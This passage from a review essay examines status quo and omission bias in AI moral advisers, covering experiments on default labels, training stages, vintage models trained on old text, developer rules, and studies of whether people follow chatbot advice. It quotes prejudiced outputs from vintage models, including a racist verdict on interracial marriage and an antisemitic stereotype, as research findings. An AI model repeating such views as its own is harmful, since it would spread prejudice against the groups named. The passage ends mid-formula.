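Dolan illustrates the models' preference for inaction with a proposal to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. The models tended to recommend keeping the practice illegal. Doing nothing here also fits prevailing norms, so, as with the law on hitting pupils, distinguishing a preference for inaction from a preference for those norms requires a second version, in which the practice becomes legal next month unless the minister blocks it. A model with pure omission bias would let the ban lapse.

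A model that always recommended whatever most people in its society think right would have an omission rate of zero and a perfect consistency score over all 218 OMIT scenarios, even in a slave-owning society. If most people wanted the ban, the model would answer "no" to legalising the practice in the first version and "yes" to blocking the change in the second, which is a frame-consistent pair. Paired framing changes the default course of events but keeps the society's norms the same, so it detects a pull toward the default but not conformity to those norms.

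Favouring inaction is indirectly connected to favouring convention, because conventional conduct often takes no effort. A person who wonders whether to give up meat, or whether to object to a custom at work, will carry on as before unless they decide otherwise. An adviser that favours inaction will support convention in all such cases, even if it has no bias towards convention itself. But many norms require effort, such as repaying debts, visiting sick relatives and reporting crimes, and the same adviser would undermine those. In the debt scenario, a model that answers "no" to both versions leaves the relative unpaid in one and paid in the other.

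Answers that stay the same in both framings would be a better place to look for conformity. Huang found that the ten models ranked the dilemmas in broadly the same order, which could mean that they had all absorbed the same norms or that some choices are easier to defend than others. Lee and colleagues labelled each scenario by the philosophies that disagreed about it. If researchers also asked a sample of the public which outcome it would endorse, they could check how often the consistent answers side with the majority, and whether those answers still do so where the majority has the weaker arguments.

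## Tests that label one option as current or default

In the dilemmas of the previous section, the status quo was whatever would happen if nobody acted. In a simpler test, researchers tell participants that one option is already in place, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did with the inherited portfolio, or that somebody has preselected it. They then move the label to another option, keeping the options themselves the same, and the gap between the two versions again measures the bias. Researchers have mostly run such tests on budgets, business decisions and everyday choices, and their results conflict.

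### Two tests with opposite results

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, borrowed a problem from Samuelson and Zeckhauser in which a national commission divides its budget between safer cars and safer highways. GPT-3, a now-obsolete model, played 100 respondents with randomly chosen opinions about road safety. Each respondent chose among four splits of the money five times, once with no mention of a current budget and once with each split described as the current one. People would soon notice what was being tested, but a model has no memory of earlier questions unless the researcher supplies it. When no split was described as current, no respondent chose to give 60% to cars and 40% to highways. Each of the four splits, including that one, was the most common choice when it was described as current.

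For a February 2026 revision, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) repeated the experiment with five newer models, all of which favoured whichever split was current. The revision reports the strength of this effect as a coefficient *b*. If the four splits were otherwise equally attractive, a model would choose the current one with probability e^*b* / (e^*b* + 3), which gives the percentages below. The last row comes from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's pooled line for people.

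| Respondent | *b* | Chosen when current | Chosen when another split is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 46% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.91 | 45% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 0.76 | 42% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 31% | 23% |
| People | – | 38% | 21% |

The comparison with people is rough because the line for people pools many different problems. Still, four of the five models seem to favor the present budget at least as strongly as the students favored their status quo options. Some of this could be imitation, since the problem comes from the paper that made status quo bias famous, and Horton and colleagues accept that models have been trained on most published social science.

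Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found the opposite. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to go ahead with the last phase of a drug trial. GPT-4o filled in the details. In the status quo test, the model read about a decision with two options, one labeled the status quo and the other an alternative, and gave its preference on a seven-point scale. A second version swapped the labels.

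In its usual form, the score is

*m* = *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two answers and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a preference for the status quo. Suppose that higher numbers mean a stronger preference for option B. A model that answers 6 when B is the status quo and 3 when A is the status quo scores (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5. If the answers are the other way round, it scores −0.5.

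The 20 models' average score for status quo bias was strongly negative, meaning they preferred change. The only other bias with a strongly negative average was the disposition effect, people's habit of selling investments that have gained value while keeping those that have lost. A model choosing at random scored about zero, so the method doesn't produce negative scores on its own. The formula distorts the size of shifts, since a shift from 2 to 1 counts for 0.5 and a shift from 7 to 6 for only 0.14. But it can't turn a preference for the status quo in a single pair of answers into a preference for change.

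The wording could explain much of the conflict. In the highway problem, the status quo option was to "maintain present budget amounts", while the alternatives began with phrases such as "Decrease the highway program by 10% of budget". Every change therefore meant cutting one safety programme to pay for another. A model that avoids cutting safety spending would keep the present budget even if it had no bias toward the status quo. The models were also less likely to choose a budget split the further it was from the current one, which is consistent with avoiding large cuts.

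The management scenarios may instead lead models to favor change. A manager who is weighing an alternative has presumably found some fault with the present arrangement, and business writing is full of advice to innovate. A model could respond to either cue. But the two studies also differed in topic, answer format and the role the model played, and neither tested its own scenarios with the other's wording. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, had the weakest preference for the current budget of the five models given the highway problem. The safest conclusion is that a model's preference for the status quo, or for change, is not fixed across questions.

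### Labels assigned at random

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, points out that earlier prompts often mixed a status quo label with a preselected option and an implied recommendation. Experiment E in that paper separates them. Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions with two options each and asked models how probable it was that one of the options, the target, was better for the person in the story. One version had no label. The others gave the target or its rival one of three advantages:

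- It was the status quo, and the prompt said that chance had decided this.
- A form had it filled in as the default, and again the prompt said that this was random.
- An independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended it.

Switching options cost nothing. A label's effect is the difference between the model's estimate when the target option has the label and its estimate when the rival option has it. Jhang set 5 percentage points in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

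The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning, all far newer than those in the earlier studies. None of the tests confirmed an effect of the status quo label or the default, and several average effects were small. The adviser's recommendation had large effects, moving the estimates by more than 5 points in every configuration.

Jhang says that this null result does not establish that the labels have no effect. With 32 decisions, a real effect of a few points could easily go undetected. Showing that an effect is negligible takes a separate test that rules out effects above a chosen size. The models also judged which option was better for somebody else rather than making a choice themselves. Jhang didn't vary whether an option involved a loss or required action, although either could produce a preference for the present state. In the highway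 problem, every alternative involved a cut.

The random labels are the best feature of the design, but they also limit what we can conclude about ordinary use. Outside experiments, current arrangements are rarely chosen at random. An employer may have chosen the default pension plan after taking advice, and a budget may have passed several reviews. A model given such a default without explanation may take it as a hint about what is wise. Jhang's results fit this idea, since the models responded strongly to a recommendation backed by good reasons but showed no confirmed response to a label that prompts described as meaningless. It could also explain the earlier conflict, because a commission's present budget suggests expert approval, while a manager's search for alternatives suggests that something is wrong.

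This is still a hypothesis, because Experiment E had no version with an unexplained default. If estimates for such a version came close to those for the adviser's recommendation, models would be treating the default as a sign of approval. Whether that is a mistake depends on who set the default. Giving it some weight is reasonable when a careful employer chose it for the staff, but much less so when the designer of a payment app preselected a tip, which may mainly serve the seller.

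### Longer reasoning, biased users and changes inside the model

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, which might make them less sensitive to irrelevant labels. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested more generally whether longer reasoning reduces bias, using 30 scenarios from the collection that Malberg and colleagues built. The study covered six biases and seven models, and varied how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model could use for reasoning. Status quo bias was not among the six. The closest were loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing decision because one made it oneself).

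Models that reasoned were no less biased than comparable ones that didn't. Their bias was 0.031 higher on average on a scale with a maximum of 1 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). Bias also didn't reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer, but the range of reasoning lengths was limited. Kraishan found that GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average at every setting above zero, and that two other models didn't follow the reasoning limits. The study doesn't show what happens when a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens.

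On escalation of commitment, all seven models leaned the opposite way from humans. They were more willing to abandon a failing decision when the prompt described it as their own than when someone else had made it. With only five scenarios per bias, this result is not statistically reliable, but it resembles the preference for change in the larger study. Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have made them overcorrect. In the previous section's dilemmas, by contrast, step-by-step reasoning removed the average lean toward inaction. More reasoning evidently helps with some biases and not others, so we can't assume it will rid a moral adviser of status quo bias.

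Most tests give the model a single isolated question, whereas people who reflect with a chatbot have a conversation and bring their own biases to it. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested eight older models with no earlier user message, with a neutral one, and with one that displayed a particular bias. Status quo bias was one of the nine biases they measured in the models and one of the nine displayed in the user messages. Other models, not real users, wrote these messages.

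A biased message raised the overall size of biases in six of the eight models, by 0.02 to 0.05 from starting levels of 0.34 to 0.44. Most of the increase came from having any earlier message, biased or not. In five models, a biased message produced significantly less bias than a neutral one. There was no sign that models adopted the user's particular bias. A user's attachment to the present did not make a model especially prone to status quo bias, compared with other user biases.

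This is mildly reassuring about a chatbot echoing a user's conservatism, but Weerasekara and colleagues measured only the size of each bias, not its direction. They used the same management scenarios in which models had leaned toward change, so an increase in measured status quo bias could mean a stronger preference for change. They also studied only a single earlier message, while a long conversation gives a user many more chances to influence the model.

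Developers could also try to remove a bias directly, most simply by warning the model about it in the prompt. In their *CogBias* experiments, Huang and colleagues found that such warnings greatly reduced the tendency to choose whichever option came first. But for biases of judgment, a group that includes status quo bias, the warnings lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

They then intervened inside two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, with a method called activation steering. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for many pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. The typical difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and subtracting that direction while the model answers should weaken the shortcut. Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26%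 to 32%. Llama's other abilities declined little, but Qwen lost up to 19 percentage points on general tests when the researchers steered against biases of judgment.

The headline figures don't isolate status quo bias, and the judgment group's prompts make the results hard to apply to that bias. One prompt stated that earlier examples of similar situations are often a reliable guide, and the other stated that they are not. A model steered away from the first prompt may simply rely less on precedent, which could help or harm depending on whether the precedent is sound.

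### Whether a less biased model decides better

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether removing all such biases is desirable. Their first reason is that biases can serve people well. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the figures are equivalent. But a doctor may describe a treatment in terms of survival because it compares well with other treatments. A patient who responds to the wording is then using relevant information, as an employee can be when accepting a well-chosen default.

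Their second reason is that removing a model's bias does not make it neutral. Suppose a self-driving car will hit three pedestrians unless it turns, in which case it will hit one. A car biased toward inaction drives straight on, which is not neutral, but correcting the bias requires a moral decision about what the car should do instead. Dentella and colleagues add that a bias may be useful in one setting and harmful in another, and that somebody has to decide which results count as good. A company whose model is used in most of the world makes that decision for a very large number of people.

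The example of the injured deer in the previous section shows that they are right about neutrality. A model can be consistent either by having the deer killed or by leaving it alone, so a developer who trains away an inconsistency will also push the model toward one answer, perhaps without noticing.

Their argument does not make the inconsistency harmless. If the label gives no information about the options and switching has no drawbacks of its own, a model that reverses its advice when the label moves must be wrong in at least one of the two cases, even if it is unclear which. The exception is when the options are about equally good. A large difference in advice between the two versions is therefore good evidence of a fault.

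### From budgets to moral questions

These test designs apply to moral questions better than their numerical results do. Jhang's method could test whether a model defers to an existing law merely because it exists. One prompt might describe a country that chose its current punishment for theft by drawing lots, another might leave out the punishment's origin, and a third might describe a commission that adopted it after hearing evidence from all sides. Deference would be status quo bias in the first case but could be sensible in the third. A fourth prompt could describe a small ruling group that imposed the punishment for its own benefit. Real moral norms often have mixed or disputed origins, so a model that treats every unexplained norm as if a careful commission had approved it would give too much weight to existing arrangements.

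The size and direction of the effects are much less likely to carry over to moral questions. Moving a tenth of a budget from highways to cars does not wrong anyone the way an unjust law does, and people seldom build their lives around a firm's marketing plan. A label marking one organisation's current practice also does not show what society approves of. A model that readily recommends a new strategy to a manager could still favour conventional opinion on how to treat animals or prisoners.

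A different test by Malberg and colleagues comes closer to that concern. It gave models two opinions about how to handle a management task, labeled one as the majority's, and then swapped the labels. As a group, the 20 models that leaned toward change in the status quo test leaned toward the majority in this one, with an average score of 0.33. GPT-4o scored 0.66, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.80, and Mistral Small 0.01. Some of this deference may be reasonable, since the majority may know something, and the opinions were about business. Still, the status quo test alone would not have shown the models' preference for agreeing with most people.

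## Comparisons of training stages, training data and developers' rules

A tendency to favor inaction or prevailing norms could come from the text a model learns from, the further training that turns it into an assistant, or the rules its developer writes for it. The remedy depends on the source, because a developer can quickly rewrite a rule but can't change what people have already written.

### Base models and their chatbot versions

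Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. In the second, fine-tuning, developers train the model further to behave like an assistant. They have it imitate example answers, and then usually reward it for the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

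In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the training stage at which omission bias and yes–no bias appear. As Dolan reports, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed both biases strongly and the other two versions did not. Because Centaur was also fine-tuned, the cause seems to be the kind of fine-tuning that makes a chatbot rather than fine-tuning in general.

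Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good behaviour. He added that ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such problems. Someone who rates one answer at a time cannot see that the model would contradict itself if the question were reversed, and a cautious "no" may look responsible both times. Cheung and colleagues warn in their paper, as quoted in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, that the intuitions of laypeople and developers can be "a bad guide to moral AI".

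The study covers only one family of models, and the base model's result is ambiguous. A model that answered at random would also show no bias toward inaction, so a base model that only partly understood the questions could look unbiased. Centaur makes this explanation less likely because it tracks human choices. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, Centaur matched people's behaviour well even on tasks outside its training. Cheung and colleagues write only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning.

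In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two collections of example answers: Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They call this method cross-tuning. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples, producing twelve models. They measured 32 biases in each model, 30 of them with the management scenarios of Malberg and colleagues.

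Each model thus had a list of 32 scores. If the example answers caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar lists. If pretraining caused them, models with the same base should. To compare the two groupings, Itzhak and colleagues used several measures, including the silhouette score. For each model it is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is the model's average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from those in the other group. The average was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by fine-tuning data. Pretraining was therefore the better guide, and the same pattern appeared in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had made. But 0.104 is low on a scale that runs up to 1. It means roughly that a model was 10% closer to its own group than to the other.

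The conclusion also concerns the whole list of biases, and status quo bias doesn't follow it. These are the twelve scores for that bias, with positive numbers meaning a preference for the status quo:

| Base model | Fine-tuning data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| T5 | Flan | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
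| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

OLMo with Tulu-2 clearly favored change in two runs and the status quo in the third, although only the random seed differed. Flan-T5, the publicly released model that the T5–Flan runs were meant to approximate, scored 0.86, far above all three T5–Flan runs. Neither the base model nor the training data predicts these scores well. For this bias, the experiment mainly shows that two developers could follow the same training procedure and produce one model that favors change and another that favors the status quo.

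Both studies can be right about where biases come from, because they make different comparisons. Cheung and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues' cross-tuning study compared fine-tuned models with one another. Suppose that base model A starts with a bias of 0.00 and base model B with 0.10, and that one set of example answers adds 0.40 to any model and another adds 0.42. The four resulting models score 0.40, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.52. These scores fall into pairs by base model, as in the cross-tuning study, yet most of the bias in each model came from fine-tuning. A comparison that includes only fine-tuned models cannot detect an effect that all fine-tuning shares.

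Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one test of it, the base versions of T5 and OLMo both scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data in their cross-tuning experiment, each model's bias kept its direction, with averages of −0.20 and −0.23 for OLMo and 0.10 and 0.08 for T5. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of the bias, but the bias showed only after fine-tuning.

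The twelve models in the cross-tuning experiment also had no training on people's ratings, which is the step that Maier blames. Tulu-2 and Flan only supply answers to imitate. To settle whether training on ratings causes the bias, researchers would have to train several base models on ratings and give them paired moral dilemmas before and after each stage of training. So far, the best evidence on omission bias in moral advice suggests that chatbot training causes it, but that evidence comes from one family of models.

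### Text from one period

A model could absorb prevailing norms directly from its training text. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, warned that a model trained on the language of one moment can preserve that moment's values after society has moved on, particularly if retraining is expensive. They called this value lock-in, a term for a belief or value becoming dominant and very hard to dislodge. In 2021 the danger was mostly that an outdated model would stay in use. Developers now replace their models every few months, so the more pressing problem is that each new model learns the norms of its own day.

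Models may pick up a custom even from text that criticises it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 read about two imaginary currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. When the prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models came to favour Tenits too, though less so when that cost them more. They did this even when the prompt reported only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would whether or not they liked Tenits. The models also became more averse to losses after reading scientific abstracts that described strong loss aversion as a bias. These choices were about money, and the models read the text in the prompt, not during training. But if training works similarly, a book that deplores a practice while describing how common it is could teach a model that the practice is normal.

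In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues argued that AI systems can lock in prevailing values by reinforcing them, and so prolong practices that later generations would condemn. As a remedy, they proposed research on "progress alignment", in which a system learns how human morality has changed as well as what people believe now. They collected text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries and trained a smaller and a larger model on the text from each century. Researchers can use these models to test whether a method keeps up with changing values or anticipates the next change.

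One of their baseline methods extends past trends in a straight line. If approval of a punishment fell from 80% in one century to 60% in the next, the method would predict 40% for the century after. It isn't tied to present norms, but it treats whatever direction change takes as progress. Applied to a society that was becoming crueller, it would recommend more cruelty. Judging which changes were improvements requires a separate standard, and people disagree about that standard for the same reasons they disagree about morality.

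The ProgressGym models also started from modern Llama models, which had already been trained on text about later events. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that giving a modern model a few old texts to imitate did not reproduce even the style of the period. They tentatively concluded that a model may need to be trained on period text from the beginning.

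Several groups have now built such models. The largest with published moral judgments is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented as a "vintage" model in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and was trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had talkie and GPT-5.5 complete sentences about twelve moral subjects from old opinion polls, giving a verdict and a reason. In talkie's completions, the death penalty for murder was justifiable because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime, and hitting a misbehaving child was justifiable because it prevented worse behaviour. Its verdict on marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful", and the reason it gave was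 that racial differences are hostile to harmony.

The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve subjects. That figure doesn't measure how much moral views have changed since 1930, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested subjects, some of them from polls in which opinion had shifted most. They also found that talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on only five of the eight Gallup subjects. Those polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some of the mismatch may reflect real change in public opinion.

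Evidence from models in other languages is similar but less systematic. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a Polish model trained on text from before 1918. When prompted with the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small version continued with the period's stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger version invented alarming population statistics. When given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, the larger version wrote a birth notice with no ethnic subject. These are single samples, but they illustrate how a prejudice can stay hidden until somebody raises the topic. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, similarly warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

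None of these models represents everyone who lived at the time. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, from the history newsletter Res Obscura, explored which characters talkie tends to adopt and found mostly physicians, journalists, gentlemen and others of the sort who got into print. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them, and that training may flatten the differences between writers. Likewise, the "prevailing norms" a modern chatbot learns are those of people who write a great deal, which may differ from what most people think.

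### Whether a model can reason beyond its data

Yakura and colleagues drew 25 completions per subject from talkie and preferred the verdict that came up most often, so their method was designed to find the typical view. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a model can never get past the morality of its text. On euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, talkie gave verdicts on both sides. The text from before 1931 includes John Stuart Mill on the subjection of women and a century of writing against slavery, and a model trained on it has learned from the dissenters as well as the majority. Asking for a typical answer of at most twelve words draws on little of that material.

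People who talked freely with talkie often pointed out that its answers favoured equality in the abstract but included unequal judgments about particular groups. The search for reflective equilibrium is meant to resolve such conflicts, and many reformers began by holding on to the principle. Talkie therefore had a principle it could use to criticise the norms of its time, but it didn't do so unprompted.

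A fairer test would show talkie its own principle beside its own verdict, with the best arguments of the day on each side, and record which one it revised. The result would still be hard to interpret, because talkie is a weak reasoner by current standards. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered 56% of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 77% for a modern model less than a third of its size. If talkie kept its prejudices, the cause might be poor reasoning rather than the age of its training text.

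If a vintage model gave up the views of its period, the reason might be that later text had leaked into its training data. Luo and colleagues report that talkie can name the American president of 1936, so its training must have included some text from after its cutoff date. They also argue that the usual fine-tuning methods reintroduce modern perspectives, because modern people or models supply the examples and ratings. For their own model, whose training data stops at 1913, they built the example answers almost entirely from words in the old source passages. That precaution supports the view that fine-tuning can change a model's outlook as well as its style. Without it, a vintage model that came to accept interracial marriage might simply have learned the answer from its twenty-first-century trainers.

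GPT-5.5's answers are no better evidence of independent thought. Participants who talked to it found it familiar and broadly in line with their own values, though some saw a liberal bias. A model that agrees with the prevailing views of 2026 on ten questions may have learned its morality the same way as one that agrees with those of 1930. Most readers will think GPT-5.5's answers are better, but they would need another reason to believe it reached them by reasoning.

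Standard tests of moral judgment can't supply that reason, since they usually score a model by its agreement with people. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) drew moral judgments out of base models without human labels, by searching for a coherent set of verdicts. The method outperformed both the ordinary base models and the chatbots on two collections of moral questions. Base models evidently have fairly orderly moral views before fine-tuning. But the "correct" answers were people's judgments, so the search largely recovered common opinion. Making a model's views more coherent brought them closer to prevailing norms, so coherence alone may not lead a model away from those norms.

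A model's explanations can mislead in the other direction. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages. Most adults are at the fourth, where people appeal to law and social order. People at the highest two appeal to principles by which the law can be judged. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models of all sizes give explanations from the highest stages, with little variation between dilemmas. It proposes that fine-tuning teaches models to sound like mature moral reasoners without teaching them the reasoning, and calls this "moral ventriloquism". This is a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to look at models' verdicts, because a chatbot can appeal to universal principles in every answer and still recommend whatever its society already does.

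Talking with old models might be more useful than treating them as authorities. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to predict and discuss the views of either talkie or GPT-5.5. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings of people today hardly changed. The difference between the groups in how many participants reported reconsidering their own values was within the margin of error, though some in the talkie group wondered what future generations would find shocking about the present. Participants knew which kind of model they had, and the researchers measured the effect within minutes, so it may have been short-lived. Seeing how much norms have changed can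 also either weaken or strengthen status quo bias, because present norms can look like one stage among many or like the final one.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also write down how their models should behave and train the models accordingly. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic leaves Claude free to reach new and controversial conclusions when it discusses ethics, but wants it to have a very strong default toward conventional, expected behaviour. Above all, Claude should respect basic values that most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation and support for fairness and keeping one's word. Claude should be suspicious of even a convincing argument if its conclusion seriously conflicts with those values. Anthropic also writes that it doesn't want the mistakes of our time and place to limit Claude's ethics,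 and that it hopes Claude will use legitimate argument to help people see further.

OpenAI's Model Spec deals more with influence on users. The first version, from May 2024, told models not to try to change anyone's mind. The February 2025 version instead tells them to seek the truth together with the user, and forbids steering people toward the model's own agenda. On moral questions where cultures or groups differ, the model should by default describe the views without endorsing one. OpenAI makes an exception for positions that violate fundamental human rights. For example, a model asked whether slavery was acceptable should answer that it was wrong.

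The safety case for such defaults is serious. A chain of plausible steps can end in a terrible conclusion, and a model in the middle of a conversation often can't check the facts or consult anybody. Some users construct such chains on purpose. A model's mistake can also harm more people than one person's usually does, because it recurs in every conversation where the same argument comes up. Predictable behaviour is also easier to supervise. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could shift public debate if the opinions it shared leaned slightly in one direction, and that direction might be wrong.

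How much these rules limit moral criticism depends on which norms they protect. General shared values, such as opposition to cruelty, have usually helped reformers. Opponents of slavery pointed to exploitation and broken families, which everyone could recognise as bad, and argued that the law permitted what morality forbade. In 1930, a rule protecting such values would have given a model grounds to question talkie's verdict on hitting children. A default toward conventional conduct is more restrictive, because hitting children was conventional then. The two parts of Anthropic's rule can therefore conflict, and will tend to do so over practices that are both common and harmful. Anthropic mainly addresses this by allowing Claude to argue that a practice is wrong but not to take drastic action based on its own argument. That still allows most of the help someone would want with moral thinking,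 provided that training preserves the distinction between arguing and acting.

Neutrality has a different drawback, which is that someone has to decide which questions are still open and will probably do so by today's standards. An American company that wrote a neutrality rule in 1850 might well have listed slavery among the subjects on which a model should describe both sides. The model would give the accepted answer on questions that people regard as settled and take no position on contested ones until opinion had changed, so it would follow moral change without ever contributing a judgment of its own. A neutral account of the arguments could still weaken a user's attachment to the status quo if it included serious positions that few people hold. Reporting only the two most popular views would have much less effect.

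Yakura and colleagues encountered this reticence in GPT-5.5. In 94 of 300 attempts, it assessed the question instead of taking a position on it, so they had to restrict it to two possible answers. One would expect this behavior from OpenAI's rules, although other parts of the model's training could also have produced it. It differs from the omission bias that Cheung and colleagues found in Llama 3.1, which clearly recommended doing nothing. A user asking whether to intervene might take either response as permission to leave things alone.

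## Experiments on individuals who reflect with an AI

A biased adviser matters only if people follow it. According to Dolan, Cheung and colleagues left that question for future work.

Outside ethics, there is evidence that slanted text from a model changes what people do. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries made the product sound better. Moral advice could work differently, since people tend to say they distrust it when it comes from a machine.

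### Whether people follow an AI's moral advice

In 2023, Krügel and colleagues gave participants trolley problems, in which somebody can save several people by sacrificing one, along with advice that ChatGPT had written beforehand. Participants' judgments moved toward the advice. But Landes, Francis and Everett point out in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) that hardly anyone has to make such a choice, and that reading a fixed text is unlike talking to a chatbot.

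Landes and colleagues instead used everyday conflicts, such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but attributing the advice to him did not make it more persuasive.

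In the second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI on other problems, and then judged the dilemma again with its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless. When one participant asked how to deal with lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. People noticed that the advice was bad, yet the useless chatbot's later advice changed their judgments about as much as the same advice from the good one.

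The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for selfish advice. Some of the advice gave sensible reasons, some merely restated the story, and some gave absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated. Advice that merely restated the story moved people about 7 points, as far as advice with sensible reasons did. Advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing in it looks wrong. They note that a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues also found that adding a short justification made no difference.

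An adviser with omission bias would usually pass that check. Its reasons for advising inaction would sound sensible, and a user who asks only once cannot see that the advice would have changed with a different default. But the experiment may understate the effect of arguments. Anybody can see that $300 is more than $200, so explaining this may have added nothing. An argument new to the reader might have more effect than a recommendation alone.

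*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared advice that follows a moral rule with advice that aims for the best overall result. In the first of its four studies, 1,168 people, most of them university students in Germany, worked through nine dilemmas. Some received no advice. For the others, each recommendation was randomly chosen to be rule-based or outcome-based. Rule-based advice made people more likely to choose the rule-based option, while outcome-based advice had little effect. Here too, advice was equally effective whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

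Wolff attributes the difference to social norms, which rule-based advice supports and outcome-based advice goes against. If so, an AI could easily move people toward prevailing norms but rarely away from them. Wolff's figures count against this explanation. Without advice, only a minority of participants chose the rule-based option in four of the six moral dilemmas. In one about a lifeboat, 26% chose it without advice, compared with 37% of those who received AI advice of either type. Rule-based advice was therefore persuasive even where most participants would have broken the rule. In Wolff's second study, of 20 everyday dilemmas, selfish advice also significantly affected decisions, although few people consider selfishness a norm to live up to.

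Wolff's results also give a rough idea of how much a model's bias could affect users. People who ignored randomly chosen advice would still agree with it half the time. In the AI group the figure was 54.8%, which is what one would expect if the advice decided about 10% of the answers and had no effect on the rest. Call that share *w*. If *u* is the gap between two opposite versions of a question when people decide alone, and *m* is the model's own gap, then the gap among people who use the model is

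(1 − *w*)*u* + *wm*.

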